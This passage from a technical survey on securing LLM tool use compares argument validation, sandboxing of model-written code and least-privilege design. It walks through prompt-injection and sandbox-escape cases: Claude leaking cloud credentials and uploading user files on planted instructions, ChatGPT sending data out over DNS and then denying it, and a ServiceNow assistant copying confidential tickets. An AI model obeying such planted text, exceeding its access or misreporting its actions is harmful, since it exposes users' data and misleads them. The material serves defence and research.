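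Staff could still type their questions in ordinary language, which they couldn't do with the fixed menus described earlier. But they would get answers only to questions that the functions cover. If an employee asked whether late deliveries made customers less likely to order again, there might be no function to answer the question, even if the model interpreted it correctly. The developer could record unanswered questions and add functions for the common ones.

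For many tools this takes very little work. A calculator needs numbers, operators and a few mathematical functions, and a parser for these is a small program. Yet Liu and colleagues found that the calculator in Griptape, another framework, ran the model's code unchecked, just as `llm_math` had. TicketOracle's tool needed only the name of a concert but accepted any web address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build the address itself after checking the event's identifier, and that it refuse private addresses and redirects.

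### The objection that prompt injection is different

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Developers who accept the comparison may expect a fix that works like parameterised queries. David C argues that such a fix may never exist, because a prompt doesn't separate instructions from data. A developer who believes the problem is solved may then give an assistant powers it shouldn't have. David C advises against using a language model where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

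This is a strong argument about the boundary between the prompt and the model. Microsoft's repair applies later, between the model and the tool, where the distinction between data and instructions does exist. A database can treat a region's name as a value, and Python can compare a city's name without executing it. After such a repair, an attacker may still be able to make the model output almost anything, but the tool won't run it as code.

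David C's own advice is compatible with this reply. It favours fixed safeguards outside the model, which limit what the system can do, over attempts to keep hostile text away from the model. The two positions disagree mainly about how much an attacker can still do after the repair. For example, they can make the repaired hotel search look for the wrong city, or use a planted hotel description to produce a false recommendation. Validation also doesn't detect when a correctly formed order number belongs to somebody else, so the order lookup needs an ownership check as well.

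Validating arguments removes whole classes of flaw but leaves the model as easy to steer as before. The history of SQL injection also suggests that a known repair may spread slowly. David C dates the first descriptions of that flaw to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010, and credits its later decline to better defaults after a decade of breaches. Frameworks could shorten that period for language-model applications, since one patch to Semantic Kernel reaches every application that upgrades. But ready-made checks are still scarce. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found only one validator, for SQL, that directly fitted their attacks in Guardrails AI, a popular library for checking what models receive and produce.

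### When every program is valid input

The view works best for a tool with a narrow purpose, because the tool's developer can say what a malformed argument looks like. For example, a city argument should be a short piece of text, and a filter argument should be a comparison. A database query is more complicated, but it has to name the tables it uses, so a program can check or rewrite it.

A Python REPL has no malformed arguments in this sense. A legitimate program calls a function to open the file of orders, and a harmful program can call the same function to open the server's password file. The developer could allow only one path, but Python has many ways to open a file, and a program can assemble a path while it runs. An allowlist strict enough to block all these workarounds would probably also block much of what analysts do with tables. Liu and colleagues warn that stringent restrictions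 can stop a framework from working as intended.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian exclude attacks that inject code through a model from their classification because they consider them outside traditional web flaws. Their argument that the model merely carries an attack to an existing flaw is therefore least tested on the sales page, where the tool is meant to run the model's program. NVIDIA also makes an exception for this case. It advises that if an application must run code a model has just written, it should do so in a secure, isolated sandbox.

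## The view that code should run freely inside a sealed environment

Supporters of containment let the model write any program and run it on the sales page without screening it. They assume that some programs will be hostile, so they limit what a program can access while it runs.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team calls containment "the only scalable solution", because a sandbox limits the damage even when sanitising the code fails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The prompt included ordinary setup steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had pasted the instruction in good faith, so a filter had nothing unusual to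 detect.

Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the outgoing request. That may be too strong, since a more suspicious model could have refused, but 24 failures in 25 runs are a good reason not to depend on the model to refuse.

Asking the user to approve each action didn't work well. Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of its permission requests, and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which Claude can work largely without interruption, and permission requests fell by 84 per cent.

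### What each kind of sandbox separates

The lightest sandboxes are process restrictions, which run the program directly on the host but use the host's kernel to block some of its operations. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets code read files but blocks network connections and any writing outside the project's folder. Process restrictions add very little delay, but a policy that lets code read files also lets it read any password stored in them, unless the developer excludes those files.

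A container gives the program its own view of the files, processes and network, and can limit its memory and processor time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes containers as the most common way to isolate code written by a model, with a fresh one for each task. Containers share the host's kernel, though, so a kernel bug or a configuration mistake may let hostile code escape. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues tested whether language models could exploit such weaknesses, and Claude Mythos Preview has since reached the top of their scale.

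Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chatbot in gVisor, a container system that puts a program between the code and the kernel to handle most of the code's requests. According to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), this exposes less of the host, but gVisor can't run every program that an ordinary container can.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so hostile code that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine. Full virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, so many providers use micro-VMs, which have a stripped-down kernel. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, can start one in under 200 milliseconds. Developers who build the system in-house have more work to do. The isolation can also hide an attack. Business customers of Anthropic's Cowork assistant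 found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine.

In a remote session, the code runs on another company's machines, usually in a container or a micro-VM. Code that escapes reaches the provider's infrastructure instead of the application's server, but the developer has to send the provider the data and pay for the session. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) puts OpenAI's price at about three cents a session. At that price, opening a new session for each of 10,000 daily questions would cost about $300 a day.

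Finally, the server can send the program to the user's browser to run in WebAssembly, a code format that browsers execute in a restricted virtual machine. The user's computer then does the work, which saves the operator money.

The table shows what hostile code can still reach in a typical setup of each kind. Developers can tighten or loosen most of these limits.

| Sandbox | Which files | Which secrets | Which network addresses | Whose data |
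|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Those the policy allows | Any in readable files or passed to the process | Those the policy allows | Anyone's in the readable files |
| Container | Its own, plus any host folder the developer shares | Any the developer passes in | Often any, unless the developer blocks them | One user's if each session has its own container |
| Virtual machine | Its own disk, plus shared folders | Any the developer passes in | Those its network settings allow | One user's if each session has its own machine |
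| Remote session | Those the application uploads | Any the application sends, plus any cloud permissions attached to the session | Those the provider's settings allow | The session's, if the provider separates its customers |
| WebAssembly in the browser | Temporary files that the page supplies | None from the server, unless the page includes them | Those the browser and the page's rules allow | The user's own |

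A stronger wall doesn't change these answers: a database password inside a micro-VM is as exposed as one in a container.

### Python in the user's browser

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* explains how a developer can use Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, to avoid running the model's code on the server. The server puts the code into a web page, and the user's browser runs it under the same protections that keep websites away from personal files. A user who gets the model to write hostile code attacks only their own browser. Both applications that protected code execution in the LLMSmith tests worked this way.

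NVIDIA points out that running the code in the user's browser needs few changes to prompts and is lighter than a container or a virtual machine. But the browser needs a copy of the data. If the sales staff may see averages but not individual orders, the developer can't send them the spreadsheet. The developer also has to treat any result that comes back to the server as untrusted, because users control their own browsers.

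The employee's data is still at risk if the hostile instruction came from an outsider. panel-live's *Security Model*, which covers a tool that runs Python in the browser, points out that the code has no server to attack and no other users' data to reach. But the code can still go online, as NVIDIA's own example does to download Python packages, so the developer has to restrict which addresses the page can contact.

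The user's login can be at risk too. In October, Willison (2026) described a flaw in how ChatGPT displayed small web applications. ChatGPT kept them in a sealed frame, but researchers at Parameter Labs found a way for code to escape the frame into the main page. A logged-in user who opened a shared link could lose private data, and the code could act on the user's behalf. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

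Pyodide gives much weaker protection when a developer runs it on a server. Tokarev and Pearl (2026), in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, tested seven Pyodide-based products that restricted what the Python code could import. In all seven, the code could still reach the JavaScript program that hosted the interpreter. The restrictions were written inside Python and failed much as PandasAI's had.

The damage depended on the host program's rights. Four of the products used Node.js, which normally gives code all the rights of the server process. Deno, an alternative to Node.js, requires the developer to grant permissions such as file access. But the developers of smolagents, a framework from Hugging Face, had given Deno permission to start other programs, so the escaped code could start them too.

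The automation platform n8n responded by moving Python into separate runners, and the spreadsheet Grist moved its interpreter to Deno with limited permissions. Hugging Face removed the component. The maintainers of langchain-sandbox, which was meant for code like the sales page's, archived the project. Two other projects made no change and left isolation to the people who deploy their software.

Other developers use interpreters that can do less. Pydantic's *Security Model* describes Monty, which runs a subset of Python and has no operation that accesses the host unless the developer adds one. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison runs MicroPython, a smaller interpreter, in a WebAssembly engine that doesn't need a browser. Both probably suit calculations better than analysis that depends on the full pandas library.

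### Two gaps in the wall

Auto-GPT, an early assistant that planned and carried out its own steps towards a goal, did well in the LLMSmith tests, but its container once had a serious flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-37273 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, one way of starting Auto-GPT let code in the container change a configuration file on the host. Hostile code could alter this file, which controlled how the container started, and take over the host the next time someone started Auto-GPT.

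Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) shows that an attacker could deliver the code through a web page that a user asked Auto-GPT to summarise. The attack worked only if the user approved the commands or had turned approval off. The flaw affected only people who built the container themselves, which the official instructions did not recommend. Positive Security reported it on 14 June 2023, and the developers fixed it in version 0.4.3, released two weeks later.

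When people ran Auto-GPT directly on their computers, it put only the model's code in a container, where the code couldn't access the OpenAI key. In one respect, this protected them better than putting the whole application in a container, which left hostile code alongside the application's own files. Willison recommends the same separation for programming assistants, with the code inside the sandbox and the rest of the assistant outside.

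The second gap was in ChatGPT, whose code execution environment OpenAI had designed to prevent direct connections to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported in March that code could still look up domain names to find the numerical addresses of websites. These requests pass through outside servers, and an attacker could use them to carry small pieces of data.

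In one demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results to a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a doctor. The attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT showed no warning and, when the user asked, denied having sent the data anywhere. The researchers could also send commands back through the same channel and run them in the container. They didn't need to break into OpenAI's host, because the data they wanted was already inside the sandbox. OpenAI confirmed it had found the underlying problem itself, and it fully deployed a fix by 20 February 2026.

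Amazon's hosted interpreter had a similar gap, according to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026). The service runs code in micro-VMs, and Amazon had advertised its sandbox mode as completely isolated. After BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025, Amazon deployed a fix, withdrew it, and decided to change the documentation instead. Amazon closed the gap in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published the finding.

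The interpreter also had a role, which is a set of permissions for Amazon's other services. The default role in Amazon's starter kit could read every stored file and every managed secret in the customer's account. Hostile code could therefore collect far more than the user's uploads without escaping the micro-VM.

### Programs that use up the machine

A sandbox can limit each session's processor time, memory and disk space to keep an endless loop like MathGPT's from stopping the whole application. Chua's CIRCLE benchmark tests what happens when someone asks a hosted interpreter to use a lot of these resources.

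The benchmark has 1,260 prompts. Sixty are direct requests for a demanding task, and the other 1,200 combine 60 tasks with 20 harmless-sounding introductions, such as a claim that the user is calibrating a system. Chua sent the prompts to seven models from OpenAI and Google, each with its provider's interpreter. GPT-4.1 classified the results, although it was also one of the models tested.

| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Timed out | Other outcome |
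|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% | 10.5% |

"Other outcome" means the model suggested a safer task, asked a question or wrote inadequate code. No model refused more than 7.1 per cent of the prompts, so a developer can't rely on the model to protect the machine.

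The other columns are weaker evidence of danger than Chua suggests. Chua kept the tasks within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, such as one or two gigabytes of memory, so a completed task may have done no harm. A timeout may even show that the sandbox worked. Google stops code after 30 seconds, which probably explains Gemini's high timeout figures. Chua also concludes that disguised requests cause far more timeouts than direct ones, but the percentages cited appear to come from Gemini 2.0 Flash alone.

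*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark that covers a wider range of harm, compared two open-source interpreters. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct access to the computer's command line. OpenCodeInterpreter runs code in a sandbox, scans it for forbidden constructs and cleans the output. With GPT-3.5 Turbo in both, attacks succeeded 63.2 per cent of the time on OpenInterpreter and 60.0 per cent on OpenCodeInterpreter. The difference was larger when the attacker planted a false conversation history, at 87.1 against 66.9 per cent.

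Ba and colleagues ran both interpreters inside a container and counted an attack as successful if, for example, it deleted a file there. A sandbox could therefore protect its host completely and still do badly on this test, so the small overall difference doesn't mean that sandboxes are useless.

### Data inside the sandbox and tools that cross it

A sandbox separates code from the host, but it doesn't protect the data the code needs. Park showed this with ChatGPT's interpreter in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*. A hostile instruction made the model start a background program that replaced the links in any document the user uploaded with links to a fraudulent site. The user could then download the altered document and pass it on to colleagues. The program stopped when the session ended, but a session could last for hours.

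If the provider doesn't separate sessions properly, the damage can spread to other users. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) cites a system that leaked data between sessions because it didn't isolate their files.

Many assistants also need tools that cross the sandbox boundary, like the Semantic Kernel helper that copied files from the sandbox to the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) therefore treats the sandbox as having two boundaries. The boundary with the host protects the computer from the code, while the boundary with outside networks has to keep the code from sending out data from the sandbox or attacking other machines.

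Anthropic's Cowork assistant could leak a user's files even though it ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses. One of those addresses was Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. The company now blocks requests to its service that don't carry the session's own token. It also advises developers to treat approving an address as granting access to every function available there.

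### Applications that can leave little to steal

Supporters of containment reply that a developer can decide what goes into the sandbox. If every session is disposable, holds no secrets and has no network access, hostile code can reach only the data for the current task and has nowhere to send it.

A calculator such as MathGPT can run its code freely inside a sealed sandbox because the code needs no files. The application needs a key to call the model, but it can keep the key outside the sandbox. A page that draws charts from an uploaded file can also work this way. *AgentBay* (2025) recommends isolating data-analysis assistants from the network and limiting their resources, for example to two gigabytes of memory.

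The sales page also fits, if everyone who uses it is allowed to see all the orders. The server would copy the spreadsheet into a new sandbox for each question and delete the sandbox afterwards. A request for the server's password file would fail because the file isn't in the sandbox, and any change to the orders would disappear with the copy. The page should display answers as plain text, because an answer that loads an image from an attacker's address could send data out through the employee's browser. An instruction in a delivery note could still make the program report a false total.

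These protections help only if people use them. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40 per cent of the people who used AI programming assistants ran them in a sandbox. Respondents reported obstacles including setup and file sharing. The survey had only 80 respondents, mostly from Prasakis's own contacts and university.

Other applications need secrets and network access to work. An assistant that sends email has to reach a mail service, and one that reports current stock levels has to query a live database. BeyondTrust notes that access to stored files was a key requirement for users of Amazon's interpreter.

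Such applications can at least keep the real keys out of the sandbox. Willison describes a hosted service, Deno Sandbox, that gives the code a placeholder instead of a key. When the code contacts an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. Hostile code can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but while the session lasts it can still send that address any request the key permits.

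## The view that the model should hold no power its user lacks

An assistant that holds a key to the company's mail service can misuse it even from inside the strongest sandbox. NVIDIA's AI Red Team and OWASP therefore concentrate on the rights the model can use. NVIDIA bases this on its warning that a model's output is untrusted. OWASP, in the 2026 edition of its list, likewise tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what the model may do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If a developer does this well, an attacker who takes over the model can do nothing through it that they couldn't already do directly.

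OWASP calls the opposite condition excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three causes, using the example of an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. The developer chose a ready-made mail tool that can also send messages (excessive functionality). The tool's login permits sending as well as reading (excessive permissions), and the tool sends messages without asking anyone (excessive autonomy). A hostile email can then make the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this with a tool that only reads, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send". These limits also help when there is no attacker and the model has misunderstood a request.

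Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list. When OWASP (2026) announced the list in September, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, said expert judgement matched the record of real incidents more clearly on this risk than on any other.

### Whose rights apply to a call

NVIDIA's rule is that each call to an outside service should run with the lowest privilege of anyone who contributed text to the prompt in the current interaction. For example, an administrator might ask an assistant to summarise a document that a stranger uploaded. The administrator may read all customer records and create accounts, while the stranger may only upload documents and read their own.

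| What happens | Who has contributed text | Rights for the call |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator asks for a summary, and the assistant fetches the document | Developer and administrator | The administrator's |
| The model writes the summary | Developer, administrator and stranger | No call needed |
| An instruction in the document makes the model request a new administrator account | Developer, administrator and stranger | The stranger's, so the service refuses |
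| The administrator asks for a new account for a colleague | Developer, administrator and stranger | The stranger's, so the service refuses |

In the last row, the rule blocks a legitimate request because the software can't determine whether the administrator or the document caused the call. The administrator has to start a new conversation or create the account on the ordinary page.

"Lowest" is clear when one person's rights include all of another's. It is less clear when a salesperson and a warehouse worker have both contributed text, since each may do things the other may not. The safest reading is that a call may do only what every contributor may do. If R(p) is the set of actions open to person p, the permitted calls are those in

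R(salesperson) ∩ R(warehouse worker)

David C recommends essentially the same rule and credits it to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* traces the idea to a model that K. J. Biba developed in the 1970s, in which a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust and may no longer change anything more trusted. Lynch and Harang (2025), of NVIDIA, put it as "Once tainted, always untrusted" in their talk *From Prompts to Pwns*.

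A test of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage support tickets, closely matches the administrator example. AppOmni, a security company, says its researcher Aaron Costello created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. Costello put an instruction in one of this user's tickets. When an administrator had an assistant process the ticket, the assistant used a more powerful assistant to copy a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an assistant to give a malicious user the administrator role.

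By default, ServiceNow's assistants ran with the rights of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. Under NVIDIA's rule, the assistant would have lost those rights once it read the hostile ticket, so it could not have opened the confidential one. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) reports that ServiceNow said the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks.

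The rule doesn't cover actions that anyone may take but that can become harmful when the model holds private data. For example, anyone may open a web address. If the administrator's conversation contains a customer's phone number, a hostile document could make the model open an address on the attacker's website that contains the number. The attacker could have opened the address but didn't know the number. Lynch and Harang address this with a separate principle, that an attacker can use anything the model can see, and recommend processing sensitive and untrusted data separately.

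### Fewer and narrower tools

The easiest measure is to remove tools the application doesn't need. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that assistants can by default call any of their tools at any time, even after reading hostile text. Any attacker whose text the assistant reads can therefore reach a leftover tool. OWASP gives the example of a developer who tries an extension, switches to a better one, and leaves the old one available to the model. Ready-made extensions can also include unwanted functions, such as a document reader that can delete documents. Microsoft's main repair to Semantic Kernel was to remove `DownloadFileAsync` from the tool registry.

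The developer can then replace general tools with narrow ones. If an application has to save its output, a tool that runs shell commands could write the file, but it could also run any other command. OWASP recommends a function that only writes files. The developer should also preset the folder so that the model can't control where the file goes.

Some tools can do more than they appear to. The Unix command `find` searches for files, but it can also run a program on each file it finds. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends replacing it with a purpose-built search function.

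### The user's identity and credentials

A narrow tool can still act for the wrong person. In the transaction search described earlier, a customer might get the model to fill in somebody else's customer number. Microsoft fixes this by removing that number from the fields the model can fill in and having the server add it from the customer's login session. A customer who types somebody else's number then gets only their own transactions. Microsoft notes that this prevents one class of attack but not other kinds of prompt injection.

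The server may still contact the transaction service under a single identity that can read every account, so one mistake in the server's code could expose all of them. Microsoft and OWASP recommend using the user's own credentials instead. With OAuth, a common standard for this, the user logs in and the application receives a token that lets it act for that user within stated limits, called scopes. For example, a tool that reads a programmer's code should receive a token that only permits reading that code.

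Many of these are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists as one threat an attacker who copies such a token from an assistant or a tool and uses it elsewhere. A short lifetime, such as ten minutes, limits the damage. The key that MathGPT exposed, by contrast, worked until its owners replaced it.

Credentials need further limits when one assistant passes part of a task to another. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), the second assistant may receive some of the first one's rights but no others, and withdrawing the original permission also cancels any permissions derived from it. *Delegation Without Trust* also proposes that every step carry cryptographic proof tracing its authority back to the person who granted it.

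### Checks in the service behind the tool

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a user or program and a resource. The attack occurs when an assistant accesses a resource for a user, and

(user, resource) ∉ R but (assistant, resource) ∈ R

For example, suppose an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an assistant that has access to it for everyone's salary. OWASP advises developers to have the service behind the tool check whether each request is permitted, rather than let the model decide. Here, the database would check the employee's permissions and refuse the request.

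Developers can't assume that their framework enforces this rule. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let developers limit which tools or actions the model can use, but none checked by default whether a particular call was allowed to use the values the model supplied. A refund tool might confirm that the amount is a number and the destination is an account, but still send the money to an attacker's account. Stripe's servers may make further checks that the public code doesn't show.

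Mellafe Zuvic also built a checker, ScopeGate, which compares each call with the operator's rules before the tool runs. In a test with an invented shop, LangChain's standard code carried out a call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the shop's list. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again.

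The checker's own developer ran this small test, and an early version of ScopeGate wrongly accepted a special value meaning "not a number" as an amount under the spending limit. A developer can find and permanently fix such a bug, but a model's tendency to obey is much harder to fix. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the rules may come from a model, because an injection that corrupts the call could then corrupt the rules too.

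The same paper gives a reason to want such checks even with a good model. In tests of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3 per cent of trials on average, and the leading ones in 18.9 per cent. A company that switched to a cheaper model would still have the checks.

### A restricted account and an audited registry

The tool's own code may have a flaw, so the process that runs it should also have few rights. OWASP describes an assistant that recommends products and only needs to read a table of products. The database should let the assistant's account read that table, but not change it or access any others. The operating system can restrict the sales page's process in the same way. For example, it can deny the process permission to rewrite its own program files, which the LLMSmith team's attacks on other users required.

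Developers can break any of these limits when they add a feature or update a library. Lynch and Harang also warn that developers probably have more tools than they think. An automated test at every release can compare the list of tools the server sends to the model with a list that a person has approved. It should compare the parameters too, since the dangerous part of `DownloadFileAsync` was a parameter for the file's location. If the lists differ, the release waits until somebody has reviewed the change.

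The test has to include tools that one assistant can reach through another. By default, ServiceNow put assistants in the same team when a company deployed them to the same chat channel, and let them find one another. A reviewer who checked only the ticket-processing assistant's tools would have missed the tools used to do the damage. A test at release also can't cover tools that the application loads later, so the server should refuse any call to a tool that isn't on the approved list.

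### The sales page without an interpreter

The developer of the sales page could replace the Python REPL with fixed calculations, in line with NVIDIA's advice to match the model's reply to permitted functions. A single function can be small enough for someone to count every call it accepts. The model fills in three fields:

- **Operation:** count, sum, average, minimum or maximum.
- **Column:** order number, month, region, product, salesperson, quantity, unit price or order value.
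- **Grouping:** one of the same eight columns, or none.

That gives five operations, eight columns and nine choices of grouping:

5 × 8 × 9 = 360 possible calls

The server checks each field against its list and rejects any value not on it. It takes the employee's identity from the session, confirms that this person may see the orders, and runs the calculation in ordinary code. "How many orders are there?" becomes a count of order numbers with no grouping. For the average order value in March, the model's call specifies the average order value grouped by month, and the page shows March among the other months. A misled model might choose an irrelevant calculation, but none of its calls can open a file.

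The developer can run all 360 calls before release, inspect the results, and remove calls that make no sense, such as one for the average region. The 40 calls (5 × 8) that group by order number return details of individual orders, because each order forms its own group. If staff may see only summaries, the developer has to remove those calls too. A region with only one order would cause the same problem, so the function should also withhold results for very small groups. Nobody could review the interpreter this way, because it accepts an unlimited number of programs.

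The server sends the result straight to the page without showing it to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern, in which the model only translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and nothing an action returns goes back into the prompt. The old assistant copied the table's first rows into the prompt, where a customer's delivery note could steer the model. The new one gives the model only the names of the operations and columns. An employee can still type a hostile message, but it can only trigger a calculation the employee was already allowed to request.

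The page can no longer answer some ordinary questions, such as "Which region sold most last month?", because that involves both a region and a month, and the function groups by only one column. The developer could add a filter with 13 settings, one for each month and one for the whole year. That would raise the number of possible calls to 4,680, but the server would still check only four short fields.

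Staff could not ask for a median or a chart, or compare the orders with a second spreadsheet, without more work. The model also couldn't explain a surprising figure or detect that it had chosen the wrong calculation, because it doesn't receive the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that, for an assistant that organises files, the pattern moves most of the work to the people who design the commands and loses most of the benefit of the model's flexible search.

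### When the attacker uses the victim's own rights

Limiting an assistant to its user's rights doesn't protect a user who has broad rights. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant with full access to a person's email and calendar. The user gains nothing by attacking it, but an outsider can send an email that makes the assistant forward private messages. The mail service will accept the request because the user is allowed to forward them. They find the same weakness in a booking assistant that has only its user's rights, because a calendar entry or hotel description may contain an attacker's instructions.

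NVIDIA's rule answers this objection but prevents some useful work. An assistant that has read a stranger's email could no longer use the owner's right to send a reply. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) measured this loss on workplace chat tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. The paper used a framework called ELBA, which can lower a model's rights to those of the source of any untrusted data it reads.

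All four models the researchers tested resisted the standard attacks even without the rule, so they simulated a complete takeover. Whenever the assistant passed hostile text to a second copy of the model, the software removed the real task and left only the attacker's text. The table gives the results out of 735 runs for each model.

| Model | Attacks resisted without the rule | Attacks resisted with the rule | Tasks completed without the rule | Tasks completed with the rule |
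|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

With the rule on, no attack succeeded, even though the model was following the attacker's instructions. This is strong evidence that the rule works when the software knows where each piece of text came from, at least for the kinds of harm in this benchmark. But the rule also blocked legitimate actions, so the number of completed tasks fell by 33 to 44 per cent, which may make developers reluctant to adopt it.

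ELBA can already reduce the loss by having a second copy of the model read the untrusted text and return its answer in a sealed form. The main model keeps its rights because it can pass the sealed answer to a tool without reading it. The tool still has to check the answer, which may contain whatever the attacker wanted.

The rule also depends on correct labels. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* points out that these systems usually treat everything the user types as trusted, so if an administrator pasted the stranger's document into the chat, the assistant would keep the same rights. The action-selector pattern would limit the harm, because even a trusted message can only select an action from the list.

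Another reply is to ask the user before any action with serious consequences. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that the question describe the real effect, such as which message and attachment will go to whom, because a user who sees only "continue?" can't judge what they are approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users will approve unsafe actions, which fits the experience with Claude Code. Confirmation probably works best for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

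### Harmless tools in combination

A developer can approve each tool separately and still miss what two of them can do together, as ChainFuzzer's results showed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that may use only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. It needs both to collect tax documents in a folder. A hostile file could make the assistant find confidential documents instead and move them to a public network drive.

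Checking each call against the user's rights doesn't solve this, because the user may be entitled to make both calls. Narrower tools help more. If the second tool can move files only within the user's own folders, the assistant can't put them on the network drive. NVIDIA's stricter advice is that a tool requiring authorisation should generally not run after any other tool in the same interaction. That would rule out many useful assistants, including one that looks up an order and then refunds it.

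The redesigned sales page avoids the problem because it has one function, and the result of one call can't affect the next. But an employee who isn't allowed to see individual orders could still work out the amount of a new one by asking for the region's total before and after it arrives and subtracting. The developer would have to look for such combinations of calls separately, since each call is harmless on its own.

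### What developers give up

General-purpose assistants are popular because they can do things their developers never planned. A developer who writes a narrow function for every task loses that flexibility and has to maintain the functions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think general-purpose assistants built on current models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees. They recommend building assistants for particular applications instead.

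The view allows an interpreter when users can already run their own programs with the same access. Suppose a company's analysts run Python programs on the order data, under accounts that can read nothing else. An assistant that runs the model's programs under the same accounts gives them no new power. The sales staff never had permission to run programs on the server, so for them the interpreter was an escalation from the start. The analysts' assistant would still need protection against instructions in the data, and a sandbox would help with that.

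A fixed list of tools also has to include every tool that any permitted request might need. A support assistant may need to issue refunds a few times a day, but unless the software changes the list for each request, the refund tool is also available while the assistant summarises a stranger's complaint.

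## Whether the tools a request needs can be decided in advance

The developer of the sales page could replace the interpreter with 360 fixed calculations because the staff's questions were fairly predictable. A general assistant for email, files and calendars has no such fixed list of tasks. It may need to send an email for one request and should be unable to send one for the next. A person or a program therefore has to choose its permissions for each request, preferably before hostile text can influence the choice.

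### The calls a request needs

Ji and colleagues, who treat any action beyond the minimum a task requires as escalation, also state this definition formally. Let q be the user's request and T_q the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. An assistant escalates its privileges if at any step it takes an action τ such that

τ ∉ T_q

An action is a tool call or a message to another assistant, together with its arguments. Emailing the right file to the wrong person is therefore an escalation, even if the request called for an email.

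Suppose a user asks, "Email the annual report in my cloud drive to John." T_q, the set of tool calls this request needs, contains one call that reads the report and one that sends it to John. But the report contains a hidden instruction to email the salary file to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it reads and sends a file the user never mentioned, and both calls fall outside T_q.

In the definition, T_q comes from an oracle, an imaginary judge that is always right. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a real system often can't know this set in advance. It then has to permit some other set of calls, G. An attacker can use any call in G that isn't in T_q, and the system blocks useful work whenever G lacks a call in T_q.

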